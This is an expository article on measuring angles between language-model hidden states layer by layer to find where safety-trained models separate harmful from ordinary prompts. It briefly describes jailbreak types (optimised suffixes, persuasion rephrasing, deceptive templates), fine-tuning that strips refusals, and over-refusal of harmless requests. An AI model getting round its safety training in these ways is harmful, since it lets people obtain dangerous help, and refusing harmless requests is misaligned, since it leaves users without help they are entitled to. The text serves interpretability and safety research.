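# Using hidden-state geometry across layers to localise harmful or adversarial behaviour in language models

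## Hidden states, the last token and the angle between two vectors

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text piece by piece. Developers train the models behind chat assistants to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. The model processes a prompt through a few dozen layers of computation, and at every layer it represents each piece of the text as a vector, a long list of numbers. Anyone with the model's weights (the numbers set by training) can record and compare these vectors. If the vectors for a cake recipe and a bomb recipe point the same way at layer 5 but in clearly different directions at layer 15, the model has begun to process the two requests differently somewhere between those layers. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison well known by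 using it to pick out a range of middle layers as the most important for refusal.

Researchers want to know at which layer a model begins to treat a harmful request differently from a harmless one, and whether knowing this helps defend the model. The method requires access to the weights, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models with roughly 1 to 70 billion parameters. Whether the largest commercial systems behave the same way is mostly a guess.

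### From text to hidden states

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each token in a table. This vector, called the token's embedding, is the same whatever the surrounding words. The layers then update the vectors in turn. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward step, which transforms the vector at each position on its own (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). A hidden state is the vector that represents one token at the output of one layer. The model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, a common size for a small open model. A prompt of 50 tokens therefore produces 1,600 hidden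 states.

Neither step overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its result to what is already there, an arrangement known as a residual connection. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, unroll this into a plain sum. If a(k) and m(k) are the vectors that the attention step and the feed-forward step of layer k add, then the hidden state after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(0) + [a(1) + m(1)] + [a(2) + m(2)] + … + [a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)]

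where h(0) is the embedding. The hidden state at any depth is the starting vector plus everything the layers have contributed so far.

Attention in these models is causal, so the hidden state at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it.

### Why researchers read the last position

With causal attention, only the final position has access to the whole prompt. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at this position, the last-token hidden state, by a matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. It then converts the scores into probabilities for the first token of the reply.

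*SDialog* (2025) reports the probabilities of the first token in responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open chat model from Meta. On harmful requests, the token "I" had an average probability of 0.95, because the model's stock refusals open with it. On harmless requests, the most likely token was "Here", with an average of 0.26. The last-token hidden states of the two groups must therefore differ by the end of the network in a way that produces these different first words, but the probabilities don't show how early the difference appears.

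Causal evidence also supports looking near the end of the prompt. In *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026), replacing hidden states there with ones from harmless runs had a far larger effect than replacing them at the beginning or middle, in every model tested. But no single token carried the full effect, so reading only one position is convenient but incomplete.

The last-token hidden state also needs careful interpretation in models that reason before they answer. In these models, a marker that opens the reasoning follows the prompt, as in the set-up of *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). The last-token hidden state is then used to predict the first word of the reasoning, and the decision to answer or refuse may come hundreds of words later.

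### The chat template and the shared starting point

Before a chat model processes a user's request, software wraps it in a chat template, a fixed frame of markers that shows who is speaking. In a typical example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the final tokens mark the start of the assistant's turn, so the model continues with an answer. Other templates are plain text. Li and colleagues, for example, put every request into a short English frame that ends with "Response:".

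Template wording varies from model to model, but within one template the last token, and therefore its embedding, is the same for every prompt. At the final position, a request for a cake recipe and a request for a bomb recipe start from the same vector. Li and colleagues built their analysis on this fact. If we write the sum above for prompts A and B and subtract one from the other, h(0) cancels, leaving the difference between what the layers added for A and what they added for B.

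Only attention can introduce a difference between the two vectors at the final position, because it brings in information from the earlier positions that hold the words of the two requests. The feed-forward step handles each position alone, so it produces identical results from identical vectors. Attention can introduce a difference from the first layer on, and any separation at layer 12 has entered through layers 1 to 12, so it makes sense to plot the separation against depth. The last word of the request would be a worse place to compare the vectors, because "cake" and "bomb" have different embeddings and the vectors would already differ before the first layer.

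In some architectures, the starting vectors are not quite identical. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes a starting vector that combines the token's embedding with a second vector for its position, so two prompts of different lengths have slightly different starting vectors at the last token. The Llama, Qwen and Gemma models that supply much of the evidence add position information during attention instead, so their starting vectors match exactly.

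The template's ending also affects behaviour. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) deleted the template tokens that follow the request and measured how often three chat models still refused the plainly harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set. The refusal rate fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama-2-7B, from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2-7B, and from 96% to 58.9% for Llama-3-8B. Refusal in these models therefore depends partly on the tokens at which researchers take their measurements. Results obtained with one template may not carry over to another, and Li and colleagues used a single generic template for four models from different developers.

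### Cosine similarity and angle

To compare two hidden states, researchers usually ask how far they point in the same direction and ignore how long they are. For vectors u and v, the cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) uses an equivalent method, scaling both vectors to length one and taking their dot product. The result ranges from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for a right angle, to 1 for the same direction. The angle is the inverse cosine of this number.

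A toy model has two layers and vectors of two numbers. The vectors for an ordinary prompt and a harmful prompt both start at (4, 0). Layer 1 adds (0, 3) to the ordinary prompt's vector and (−1, 4) to the harmful one's, which gives (4, 3) and (3, 4). Their dot product is 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. Layer 2 adds (1, −3) and (3, 4) respectively, which gives (5, 0) and (6, 8). Their dot product is 30, the lengths are 5 and 10, and the cosine is 30/50 = 0.60.

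| | Ordinary prompt | Harmful prompt | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | 1.00 | 0° |
| After layer 1 | (4, 3) | (3, 4) | 0.96 | 16.3° |
| After layer 2 | (5, 0) | (6, 8) | 0.60 | 53.1° |

In layer 2, the harmful prompt's vector doubled in length but kept the same direction. The angle between the two vectors widened only because the ordinary prompt's vector turned. The cosine between two vectors doesn't show which one turned, and this is easy to forget when a graph shows harmful prompts "separating" from ordinary ones.

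Cosine also does not change in proportion to angle. A fall in cosine from 1.00 to 0.96 corresponds to an increase of 16.3 degrees, while an equal fall from 0.60 to 0.56 corresponds to only 2.8 degrees. A plot of cosines therefore makes large changes in angle look small when the values are near 1. Li and colleagues switched to angles for this reason, to see at which layers two kinds of prompt diverge.

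### Refusal and the ways it fails

Safety training teaches a chat model to refuse harmful requests, typically through example answers and human judgements of which answers are better. Older models refuse in set phrases. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 72% of 144 bare refusals from OpenAI's GPT-4o were the same sentence. Newer models vary the wording and give reasons. Many studies count refusals by searching replies for stock phrases, so the counts become less reliable as those phrases disappear.

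Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Zhao and colleagues give the example of Llama 3 declining to explain how to "strangle options", a trading strategy. A jailbreak prompt is a harmful request worded or disguised so that the model answers it. Zhao and colleagues tested three kinds: requests followed by a string of tokens that an algorithm has optimised to make the model comply, requests rephrased using persuasion techniques, and requests inserted into a ready-made deceptive template.

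Harmful fine-tuning attacks the model instead of the prompt, using further training to remove the model's refusals. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten to a hundred harmful examples can be enough. Training on entirely harmless data can also weaken refusal without anyone intending it, which worries companies that adapt open models for their own products.

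This work repeatedly uses two tools to read hidden states: directions and linear probes. A direction is a vector along which two classes of prompt differ. The simplest way to find one is to average the hidden states of many harmful prompts at one layer, do the same for ordinary prompts, and subtract one average from the other. The dot product of a new prompt's hidden state with this direction is then used as a score. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on hidden states to predict a label such as "harmful". It multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold.

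### Three meanings of "localise"

Papers in this field often report that they have localised refusal, harmfulness or safety in certain layers. "Localised" can mean finding where a difference becomes visible, where the model computes it, or where a defence can be placed.

If the angle between harmful and ordinary prompts starts to widen at layer 10, or a linear probe can tell the two apart there, the hidden states at that layer contain information that distinguishes the prompts. Later layers may never use that information, however. Barez and colleagues stress this limit of probes, and it applies equally to angles. The residual connection carries vectors forward by addition, so a trace of earlier processing can remain in the hidden state without affecting the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) identifies components that researchers can alter to change a probe's reading without changing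 the model's behaviour.

Researchers have to intervene on a model to learn where it computes the difference that determines its answer. They usually use activation patching, which replaces a hidden state in one run with the hidden state from another run to see what changes in the output. The depth found this way can be far from the depth at which a probe works best. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, studied how Llama-3.3-70B, a model with 80 layers, represents the expertise of its conversation partner, which it had to infer from how the partner wrote. A probe picked the right one of four levels most often at layer 8, with 79% accuracy against 25% for guessing. When they injected the difference between two partners at layer 8, only about 1% of it reached a readout at the last layer, compared with 86% when they injected it at layer 36. The study covers one model, 28 synthetic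 dialogues and an attribute unrelated to harm, so the particular layers mean little for refusal.

It is even harder to establish which layers to defend. A defender might monitor certain layers, edit them, or keep their weights fixed while a customer trains the rest of the model. Whether the defence works depends on what an attacker can do elsewhere in the network, and measuring the intact model cannot show that. Similarly, in research on factual knowledge, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that causal tracing, a form of activation patching that shows where a model carries a fact, gave no useful indication of which layer to edit to change the fact. Lee and colleagues ask the corresponding question about refusal, assuming an attacker who knows which layers the defender has fixed and can train all the others.

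## Computing similarity curves layer by layer

A single cosine similarity compares two prompts at one layer. To compare how a model treats two classes of prompt, researchers repeat the calculation for hundreds of pairs at every layer and average the results. Later papers mostly follow the six-step procedure of Li and colleagues.

1. Choose two sets of prompts. They took 100 ordinary and 100 harmful ones, all with different meanings.
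2. Put every prompt into the same template and fix the token position, normally the last.
3. Run each prompt through the model once. The model doesn't have to write a reply, so 200 prompts need only 200 short runs.
4. Store the last-token hidden state of every layer. For a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, this comes to 26 million numbers, or about 50 megabytes at two bytes each.
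5. Draw random pairs of prompts and compute the cosine similarity of each pair at every layer. They made 500 draws for each kind of pair.
6. Average the cosines at each layer and plot the averages against depth.

Write h(x, ℓ) for the last-token hidden state of prompt x at layer ℓ. Let a and b be two different ordinary prompts, and c and d two different harmful ones. The three pair curves are then

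ordinary–ordinary: C_OO(ℓ) = mean of cos( h(a, ℓ), h(b, ℓ) )

harmful–harmful: C_HH(ℓ) = mean of cos( h(c, ℓ), h(d, ℓ) )

ordinary–harmful: C_OH(ℓ) = mean of cos( h(a, ℓ), h(c, ℓ) )

With θ for the angle between two vectors, the angular gap is

G(ℓ) = mean of [ θ( h(a, ℓ), h(c, ℓ) ) − θ( h(a, ℓ), h(b, ℓ) ) ]

Both angles in the bracket share the ordinary prompt a. Over many samples, this gives the same answer as averaging the two kinds of angle separately and subtracting, but it is usually less noisy because an ordinary prompt with an unusual vector tends to form large angles with both of its partners, and the subtraction removes much of this shared excess.

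Comparing every pair of prompts, instead of 500 random draws, removes the randomness of sampling pairs. A hundred ordinary prompts form 4,950 different pairs, and the two sets together form 10,000 mixed pairs. Once the hidden states are on disk, a laptop can process all of them in seconds.

In models that reason before they answer, hidden states can be compared at two points. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* keeps the same numbers of prompts and pairs, and reads the hidden states at the marker that opens the reasoning and at the final-answer stage. However, the set-up has no ordinary–ordinary pairs at the final-answer stage, so it lacks the baseline needed to compute an angular gap there.

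### From cosines to degrees

The same drop in cosine can correspond to very different changes in angle. A drop from 0.99 to 0.97 is about 6 degrees, while a drop from 0.50 to 0.48 is only about 1.3 degrees. Every pair starts at a cosine of 1, or very near it, so a cosine plot compresses the first few degrees of separation, which matter most for finding the layer where a gap begins.

Suppose that at some layer one draw gives a cosine of 0.90 between two ordinary prompts, and 0.70 between the first of them and a harmful prompt. The angles are 25.84 and 45.57 degrees, so the gap is 19.73 degrees. Averaging the gaps over all the draws gives the gap curve's value at that layer.

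The conversion to degrees has to come before the averaging. Two pairs with cosines of 0.98 and 0.82 have an average cosine of 0.90, which corresponds to 25.8 degrees, but their angles are 11.5 and 34.9 degrees, which average 23.2. Converting two averaged cosine curves from a published figure will therefore give a somewhat different gap from the formula's.

Rounding can distort angles in the early layers. Many models run in bfloat16, a compact number format in which the largest value below 1 is about 0.996. A cosine stored in that format is either exactly 1 or at most about 0.996, so the angle can't take any value between 0 and about 5 degrees. Converting the hidden states to 32-bit numbers before computing the cosine avoids this.

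### The three phases

Li and colleagues applied the procedure to four small chat models: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-2B-it and Phi-3-mini. They report the same three phases in each. Over the first few layers, the ordinary–ordinary and ordinary–harmful curves nearly coincide, so the angular gap is close to zero. From somewhere in the middle layers, the gap widens at an increasing rate, then levels off. Pairs of harmful prompts show no marked separation at any layer, which is consistent with the models opening every refusal in much the same words.

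The phases have replicated well. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, reran the analysis on the same four models and found the same curves. When they replaced the harmful prompts with nine other sets, all sampled from one large public dataset, the phases appeared at nearly the same layers each time. They kept the same 100 ordinary prompts throughout, so the replication doesn't show how much the curves depend on those prompts. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) also reports a gap near zero in the earliest layers.

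The choice of template seems to matter little. Li and colleagues replaced their generic frame with each model's own chat template and replotted the curves. The cosines shifted slightly, but the layers at which the gap opened and levelled off stayed largely the same. They judged this by eye, and two templates per model is a small sample. The result is still reassuring, because the template's closing tokens strongly affect refusal.

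The choice of which vector to compare at each layer probably matters much more. Karamat, Hassan and Chamon (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models*, ran a similar analysis on two vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL2.5-4B. Instead of the last token's hidden state, they used a pooled one, which combines many positions into a single vector. In the language part of both models, the gap was largest in the early layers and generally shrank with depth, roughly the reverse of the three phases. A pooled vector includes the words of the request, which already differ before the first layer, so its curve doesn't have to begin at zero. The models and data also differ, however, so pooling may not be the whole explanation.

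Li and colleagues argue that the gap doesn't simply reflect the two sets of prompts being different kinds of text. If it did, they write, the curves would separate in the earliest layers, and they don't. This argument is weak, because all prompts share a starting vector at the last position, so a mere difference in wording could also take several layers to appear. Their second argument is better. They ran the same prompts through the pre-trained versions of three of the models, from before safety training (Phi-3's was not public), and saw no noticeable gap at any layer. The prompts alone therefore cannot account for the gap in the chat models. But chat training changes much besides refusal, and the comparison doesn't show which part of that training opened the gap.

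The paper treats the widening phase as only a first estimate of where the safety layers lie, then refines that estimate by scaling the weights of candidate layers.

### A different angle: one prompt, two layers

Another measure looks almost identical on paper and often gets confused with the angular gap. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, wanted to know which layers they could delete from a model at little cost. They took the last-token hidden state of a single text at two depths, n layers apart, and computed

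d(ℓ, ℓ + n) = (1/π) arccos( cos( h(x, ℓ), h(x, ℓ + n) ) )

Dividing by π puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is a right angle. The cosine of 0.90 in the example above gives 0.14. They averaged this distance over 10,000 passages of ordinary web text, found the block of n layers across which the vector changed direction least, removed it, and trained the model a little further to repair the damage. The choice between cosine and angle hardly matters here, as they note, because they are looking for the smallest distance and the conversion preserves the ranking. The angular gap subtracts one angle from another, so it also depends on the spacing between values.

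The angular gap compares two prompts at the same layer, while Gromov's distance compares a single prompt's vectors at two layers. Neither determines the other. For example, a layer can turn every prompt's vector by 60 degrees in the same way and leave the angles between prompts unchanged. The layer-to-layer angle shows which of two prompts' vectors turned, which the cosine between them cannot show. For layer 2 of the toy model in the previous section, this angle is 36.9 degrees for the ordinary prompt and zero for the harmful one. Researchers could calculate it separately for each class to find out whether safety training moves the harmful prompts or the ordinary ones when it separates them.

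On its own, the layer-to-layer distance contains no information about harm. It is also a poor guide to how much a layer matters, because a layer that rotates the hidden state only slightly can still perform a computation the model needs. Gromov and colleagues could remove up to about half the layers of Llama-2-70B before its accuracy on question-answering tests collapsed, and the blocks with the smallest distances were mostly deep ones. But scores on grade-school mathematics and on a test of common sense fell as soon as they removed any layers.

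Neighbouring layers are similar partly because each layer adds to a running sum. Suppose each layer adds a vector of the same length at right angles to everything before it, so that every layer contributes something entirely new. Ignoring the starting vector, the sum turns by 45 degrees from layer 1 to layer 2, but by only 10.3 degrees from layer 30 to layer 31, because the sum has grown. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) calculated how this affects a score they call effective depth, which uses the similarity between layers to estimate how many distinct states a model passes through. With L such layers, the score is 2L/(L + 1), which stays below 2 however deep the model is. Fifteen of the sixteen language models they measured scored even lower, which they attribute mostly to layers adding similar vectors. They warn against taking a low score as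 evidence that a model leaves its layers unused.

The same arithmetic affects how to interpret the plateau. From one layer to the next, the angle between two prompts' vectors can change by at most the sum of the angles through which each vector turns. If the vectors turn less with depth, the gap can change less too. Li, Su and colleagues describe the plateau as the phase in which the model has fully distinguished the two kinds of prompt. It may also arise partly because each layer's contribution is added to a sum of many earlier ones.

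### Random pairs, class means or matched pairs

Random pairs are easy to form, since any two lists of prompts will do, and they reflect the variety within each class. Their drawback is that the angular gap depends on both the distance between the classes and the spread within them.

A little algebra separates the two. Scale every hidden state to length one, and call the average ordinary vector m_O and the average harmful vector m_H. For independent prompts, the mean dot product equals the dot product of the means, so C_OO = m_O · m_O, C_HH = m_H · m_H and C_OH = m_O · m_H. It follows that

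C_OO + C_HH − 2 C_OH = |m_O − m_H|²

The distance between the class means therefore depends on all three pair curves, and using only two can mislead. For example, if m_O is (0.8, 0) and m_H is (0.8, 0.4), then C_OO and C_OH are both 0.64, so those two curves coincide even though the means are 0.4 apart. The difference appears only in C_HH, which is 0.80. Li and colleagues plotted all three curves for the chat models but only C_OO and C_OH for the pre-trained ones, so their finding of no gap before safety training is a little less conclusive than it looks.

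The opposite error can occur when the harmful prompts are simply more varied than the ordinary ones. Greater variety among vectors of length one shortens their mean, so the harmful prompts will lie further from an ordinary prompt than other ordinary prompts do, even when the means of both classes point in the same direction. To guard against this, Karamat and colleagues compare the mean angle between mixed pairs with the mean angle within the safe class and the mean angle within the unsafe class. They count a layer as a candidate only if the mixed pairs exceed both baselines. In the early layers of InternVL's image encoder, the mixed pairs exceeded the safe baseline but not the unsafe one, so the unsafe inputs lay further from each other than from the safe ones. An analysis with only the safe baseline would have marked those layers as separating the two classes.

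The simplest alternative is to compare the class means directly. Each mean averages all the prompts in its class, and the difference between the two means gives a direction for scoring new prompts. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, which scores prompts along learned directions, reports a similarly shaped curve for harmful prompts that is near zero in the early layers and rises steadily through the middle ones.

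However, two sets of prompts can have clearly different means and still overlap so heavily that the direction between the means is useless for sorting individual prompts. Sample means also differ by chance. With 100 prompts in each set, unit-length vectors and a within-class cosine of 0.70, two samples from the same class would have means about 0.08 apart, so the distance between means needs a baseline. Randomly splitting the ordinary prompts into two groups and measuring the distance between their means provides one, after correcting for the smaller group size.

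A small angular gap doesn't prove that a layer holds no information about harm. Hidden states vary along thousands of dimensions, and a shift that is small relative to their total spread may still separate the classes cleanly along one direction. A near-zero gap is therefore not enough to support the conclusion in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal* that the lower layers cannot identify malicious content. A linear probe on those layers would be a fairer test.

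Matched pairs control for differences that random pairs and class means cannot. Two separately collected lists of prompts differ in length, topic and phrasing as well as in harm, and all of these can contribute to the gap. A matched pair, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a person?", holds most of them fixed, so the average angle across such pairs is much closer to the effect of harm itself. Because swapping any word moves the vector, this angle still needs a baseline, and the natural one is a set of harmless pairs that differ by a comparable swap, such as killing a Python process and killing a Java process.

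Matched pairs take work to write, a few dozen cover only a narrow range of harms, and the harmless half of some pairs will trigger over-refusal, which blurs the contrast. Random pairs are good enough for a first curve, but matched pairs seem well worth the effort for any claim that the curve reflects harm rather than wording.

### Error bands

Li and colleagues shade a band around each pair curve to show how much the cosine varies among pairs over the 500 random draws. Judging whether a gap at layer 9 is real requires the uncertainty of the average, which the band does not show.

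The usual method, dividing the standard deviation by the square root of 500, gives a band that is too narrow because it assumes 500 independent measurements, and there are only 200 prompts. Each ordinary prompt appears in an average of ten of the 500 ordinary–ordinary pairs, so if its vector is unusual, it shifts the similarity of all ten pairs in the same direction.

As an invented example, suppose that the angle of an ordinary–harmful pair is a fixed average plus three independent deviations, one for each of the two prompts and one for their combination, each with a standard deviation of 4 degrees. For 500 random pairs, the textbook formula gives a standard error of 0.31 degrees, while the true one is 0.64. With all 10,000 pairs, the formula gives 0.07 degrees, but the true error only falls to 0.57, because the extra pairs don't add any prompts.

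An honest band comes from resampling the prompts instead of the pairs, a form of the statistical method known as the bootstrap:

1. From the 100 ordinary prompts, draw 100 with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Do the same for the harmful prompts.
2. Compute the angular gap at every layer from all pairs in this new sample, leaving out any pair in which a prompt meets its own copy.
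3. Repeat a thousand times or more.
4. At each layer, take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

All of these steps use the stored hidden states, so the model doesn't need to be run again. The exclusion in step 2 is easy to forget. The angle between a prompt and its copy is zero, and about one in a hundred ordinary–ordinary pairs would be such a pair. If the true mean angle were 25.8 degrees, including them would lower the measured mean by about a quarter of a degree and create a small spurious gap.

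Each resample should keep a prompt's hidden states from all layers together, and should keep matched prompts together as pairs. Each resample then gives a complete curve, which first rises above a chosen threshold at some layer. The spread of those layers across resamples is an error band for the start of the gap. If the band runs from layer 8 to layer 13, it is too precise to say that the model begins to separate harmful prompts at layer 10.

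Neuroscientists met these problems earlier, when they began to compare brain responses using tables of pairwise dissimilarities. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* includes a randomisation test that shuffles the stimulus labels to check whether two such tables are related. A similar test for language models shuffles the labels "ordinary" and "harmful" among the 200 prompts, recomputes the gap at each layer, and repeats. If the real gap at a layer is larger than almost all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. With 32 layers, a few may pass a 5% threshold by luck, so it is safer to compare the real gap with the largest gap in each shuffled curve across all layers.

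*Statistical inference on representational geometries* tests its methods on simulated data with no true difference to check whether false positives stay within the stated error rate. The equivalent test here takes a few lines of code that randomly split a larger pool of ordinary prompts into two sets, label one harmful, and count how often the error band excludes zero.

Resampling only measures the uncertainty from having 100 prompts of a given kind instead of thousands. It doesn't show how the curves would differ for prompts from another source, in another language or with another style of disguise. Finding that out requires collecting such prompts and recomputing the curves.

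## What distorts cosine similarity, and the controls that catch it

Error bands account for chance variation but not for biases that affect every pair in the same way, and cosine similarity is prone to several of these. A few very large dimensions can dominate the result, differences in vector length are ignored, and the two lists of prompts may differ in many ways besides harmfulness. Even a correctly measured angle can be a poor guide to which layers matter.

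### A few very large dimensions

Cosine similarity is a sum over dimensions, in which dimension i contributes uᵢvᵢ / (|u| |v|). A dimension with large values in every vector can account for almost all of that sum. For u = (10, 1, 0, 0) and v = (10, 0, 1, 0), the dot product is 100 and both lengths are √101, so the cosine is 0.99 and the angle is about 8 degrees. Without the first dimension, the vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so the cosine is 0 and the angle is 90 degrees.

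The large dimension distorts a layer-by-layer curve more if its size changes with depth. Suppose a later layer reduces the first entry from 10 to 1 in both vectors and leaves the other entries unchanged. The cosine falls to 0.5 and the angle grows from 8 to 60 degrees. A plot would show the two prompts separating at that layer, although nothing that distinguishes them has changed.

*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) measured how much each dimension contributed to the average cosine similarity between random words in four early language models. In XLNet, one of the 768 dimensions contributed 99.0% of that average in layer 10 and 99.6% in layer 11. In XLNet's final layer, cosines computed without the top dimension explained only 3% of the variance in the original cosines, so which words counted as similar depended almost entirely on that dimension. Yet setting the dimensions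 that dominated the cosine to zero inside XLNet and GPT-2 barely changed the models' predictions.

Newer models have the same problem in a more extreme form. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), every model examined so far has massive activations, a handful of entries hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual, concentrated at a single token position. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, followed them through seven Llama and Qwen models. One or two early feed-forward steps add the extreme values, the residual connection carries them through the middle of the network, and the last few layers cancel them. In the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, they appear at layer 7 and disappear in layers 35 and 36. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that in six models a single entry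 in the input to such a feed-forward step triggers the extreme values once that entry passes a certain size.

The affected range includes the middle layers, where the angular gap usually opens. The last token is usually unaffected. Sun and colleagues found that over 98% of the vocabulary produces massive activations in first position but rarely anywhere else. The main exceptions are delimiters such as full stops and newlines, and some chat templates end with a newline. Once a token has massive activations, its vector is almost the same in every context, with cosines close to 1. If the last token had them, all three pair curves would stay near 1 through the middle layers, regardless of the prompts' content. Comparing the largest and median entries of the last-token hidden state at each layer shows whether this has happened.

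Last-token hidden states can all point in nearly the same direction. In a Gemma 3 model studied in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), their pairwise cosines at one layer were all between 0.95 and 0.99, or angles of 8 to 18 degrees. A 5-degree gap would be large in that model but modest in one whose ordinary prompts lie 60 degrees apart, so gaps in degrees aren't comparable between models.

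*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) offers a simple diagnostic, the share of variance in the single most variable dimension. Anisotropy means that vectors vary mostly along a few directions. Parupudi tested cosine and 18 other similarity measures on 19 models to see which agreed best with labelled similarities between sentences. The share predicted how far cosine fell behind. Below about 1%, no other measure beat cosine by a useful margin. Above that, measures based on the rank order of a vector's entries did better, because the largest entry counts only as the highest rank, however large it is. The share was 15% for last-token vectors from Qwen2.5-7B, 5.9% for Pythia-410M and 3.2% for Mistral-7B. If variance were spread evenly over Qwen's 3,584 dimensions, each would hold 0.03%.

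### Centring and standardising

Centring removes what all the prompts share by subtracting each layer's average hidden state from every vector at that layer. In the example above, if the average vector is (10, 0, 0, 0), centring lowers the cosine from 0.99 to 0. The shared part is often large. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averaged the vectors of each word in Gemma-2 and found that, in the deeper layers, the distance from these averages to their common centre was 0.6 to 0.7 times the centre's distance from the origin. At those distances, two words whose deviations from the centre were orthogonal would still have a cosine of about 0.7 before centring.

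The choice of average matters more than it seems. Suppose ordinary prompts scatter evenly around (10, 0) and harmful ones around (10, 2).

- Subtracting the ordinary mean puts the ordinary prompts around the origin, where they point in all directions. On average they are then at right angles both to each other and to the harmful prompts, so the angular gap is zero even though the classes differ. Only the harmful–harmful curve still shows the difference.
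- Subtracting each class's own mean erases the difference between the means altogether.
- Subtracting the midpoint, (10, 1), preserves the gap. But the two class means become (0, −1) and (0, 1), with a cosine of −1, and they would be exactly opposite however close together they had started. Their cosine is therefore meaningless after this step, although the pair curves are still usable.

The midpoint is usually the best choice for an angular gap. With equal numbers of ordinary and harmful prompts, it is the mean over all prompts.

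Centring doesn't help when the large dimension also varies a lot between prompts. If its value is 15 in one vector and 5 in another, subtracting the mean of 10 leaves 5 and −5, which still dominate the cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel found this in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. Standardising, which also divides each dimension by its standard deviation, brought cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity in nearly every layer of all four models, and worked better than the other corrections they tried.

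Standardising can also hide the difference between harmful and ordinary prompts. If every harmful prompt has a value near 5 in some dimension and every ordinary one has a value near −5, the standard deviation is about 5. Standardising turns the values into roughly 1 and −1, so a dimension that separates the classes perfectly gets no more weight than any of thousands of noisy ones. Dividing by the average of the two within-class standard deviations avoids this.

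Another option is to delete the few directions along which the vectors vary most. When Parupudi deleted the top ten from the nine models with crowded vectors, the correlation between cosine and the similarity labels rose from 0.32 to 0.42. Deleting ten random directions barely reduced cosine's deficit, so the improvement came from those particular directions. On the well-spread models, deleting the top ten slightly lowered the correlation, because those directions carried useful information. This is a serious risk here because in a sample that is half harmful, harm may be one of the largest sources of variation, and the deleted directions may include the one that separates the classes.

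Whitening goes further by removing correlations between dimensions and rescaling all directions to equal variance. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) uses it to compare a refusal direction with a reasoning direction, estimating the variances at each layer from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The hidden states have 2,048 or 3,584 dimensions, but 600 vectors can vary along at most 599 directions. The method assigns all the other directions a small constant variance, which gives them a very large weight in the cosine. Whitened cosines from so few prompts may therefore depend heavily on that constant.

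It seems safest to plot the raw curves alongside at least one corrected version. If the gap appears at layer 12 in both, large dimensions are probably not responsible. If it appears in only one, the next step is to list each dimension's contribution and see which ones cause the disagreement.

### Differences in length

Cosine discards length by design. The squared distance between two vectors shows how much this leaves out, because it splits into a part due to length and a part due to angle:

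|u − v|² = (|u| − |v|)² + 2 |u| |v| (1 − cos(u, v))

If two vectors have lengths 12 and 10 and a cosine of 0.99, the squared distance between them is 6.4. The difference in length contributes 4 and the difference in direction contributes 2.4, so a cosine plot would miss most of the squared distance.

An informal test on Pythia-1.4B, a small model without safety training, seemed to find this pattern. The cosine similarity between harmful and ordinary prompts stayed above 0.99 until the last of the model's 24 layers, but the ordinary prompts had longer vectors and, at the layer where the two groups were furthest apart, about 2.3 times the variance. The test provides little evidence about refusal, because it was small and the model had never learned to refuse. The result may also be an artifact of averaging the hidden states over all positions, including the first.

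*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen2 and Phi-3, such averaging gave a cosine of about 1.000 for practically any two inputs, even random ones, because one token near the start dominated the average. Leaving out the first position fixed the problem. The same effect could explain the difference in vector length. If the first token's vector has length M and the others are negligible, the average over T tokens has length M/T. A 10-token prompt then gets a vector twice as long as a 20-token prompt does, and a list with more varied prompt lengths gets more varied vector lengths. The Pythia test may therefore have measured little more than prompt length.

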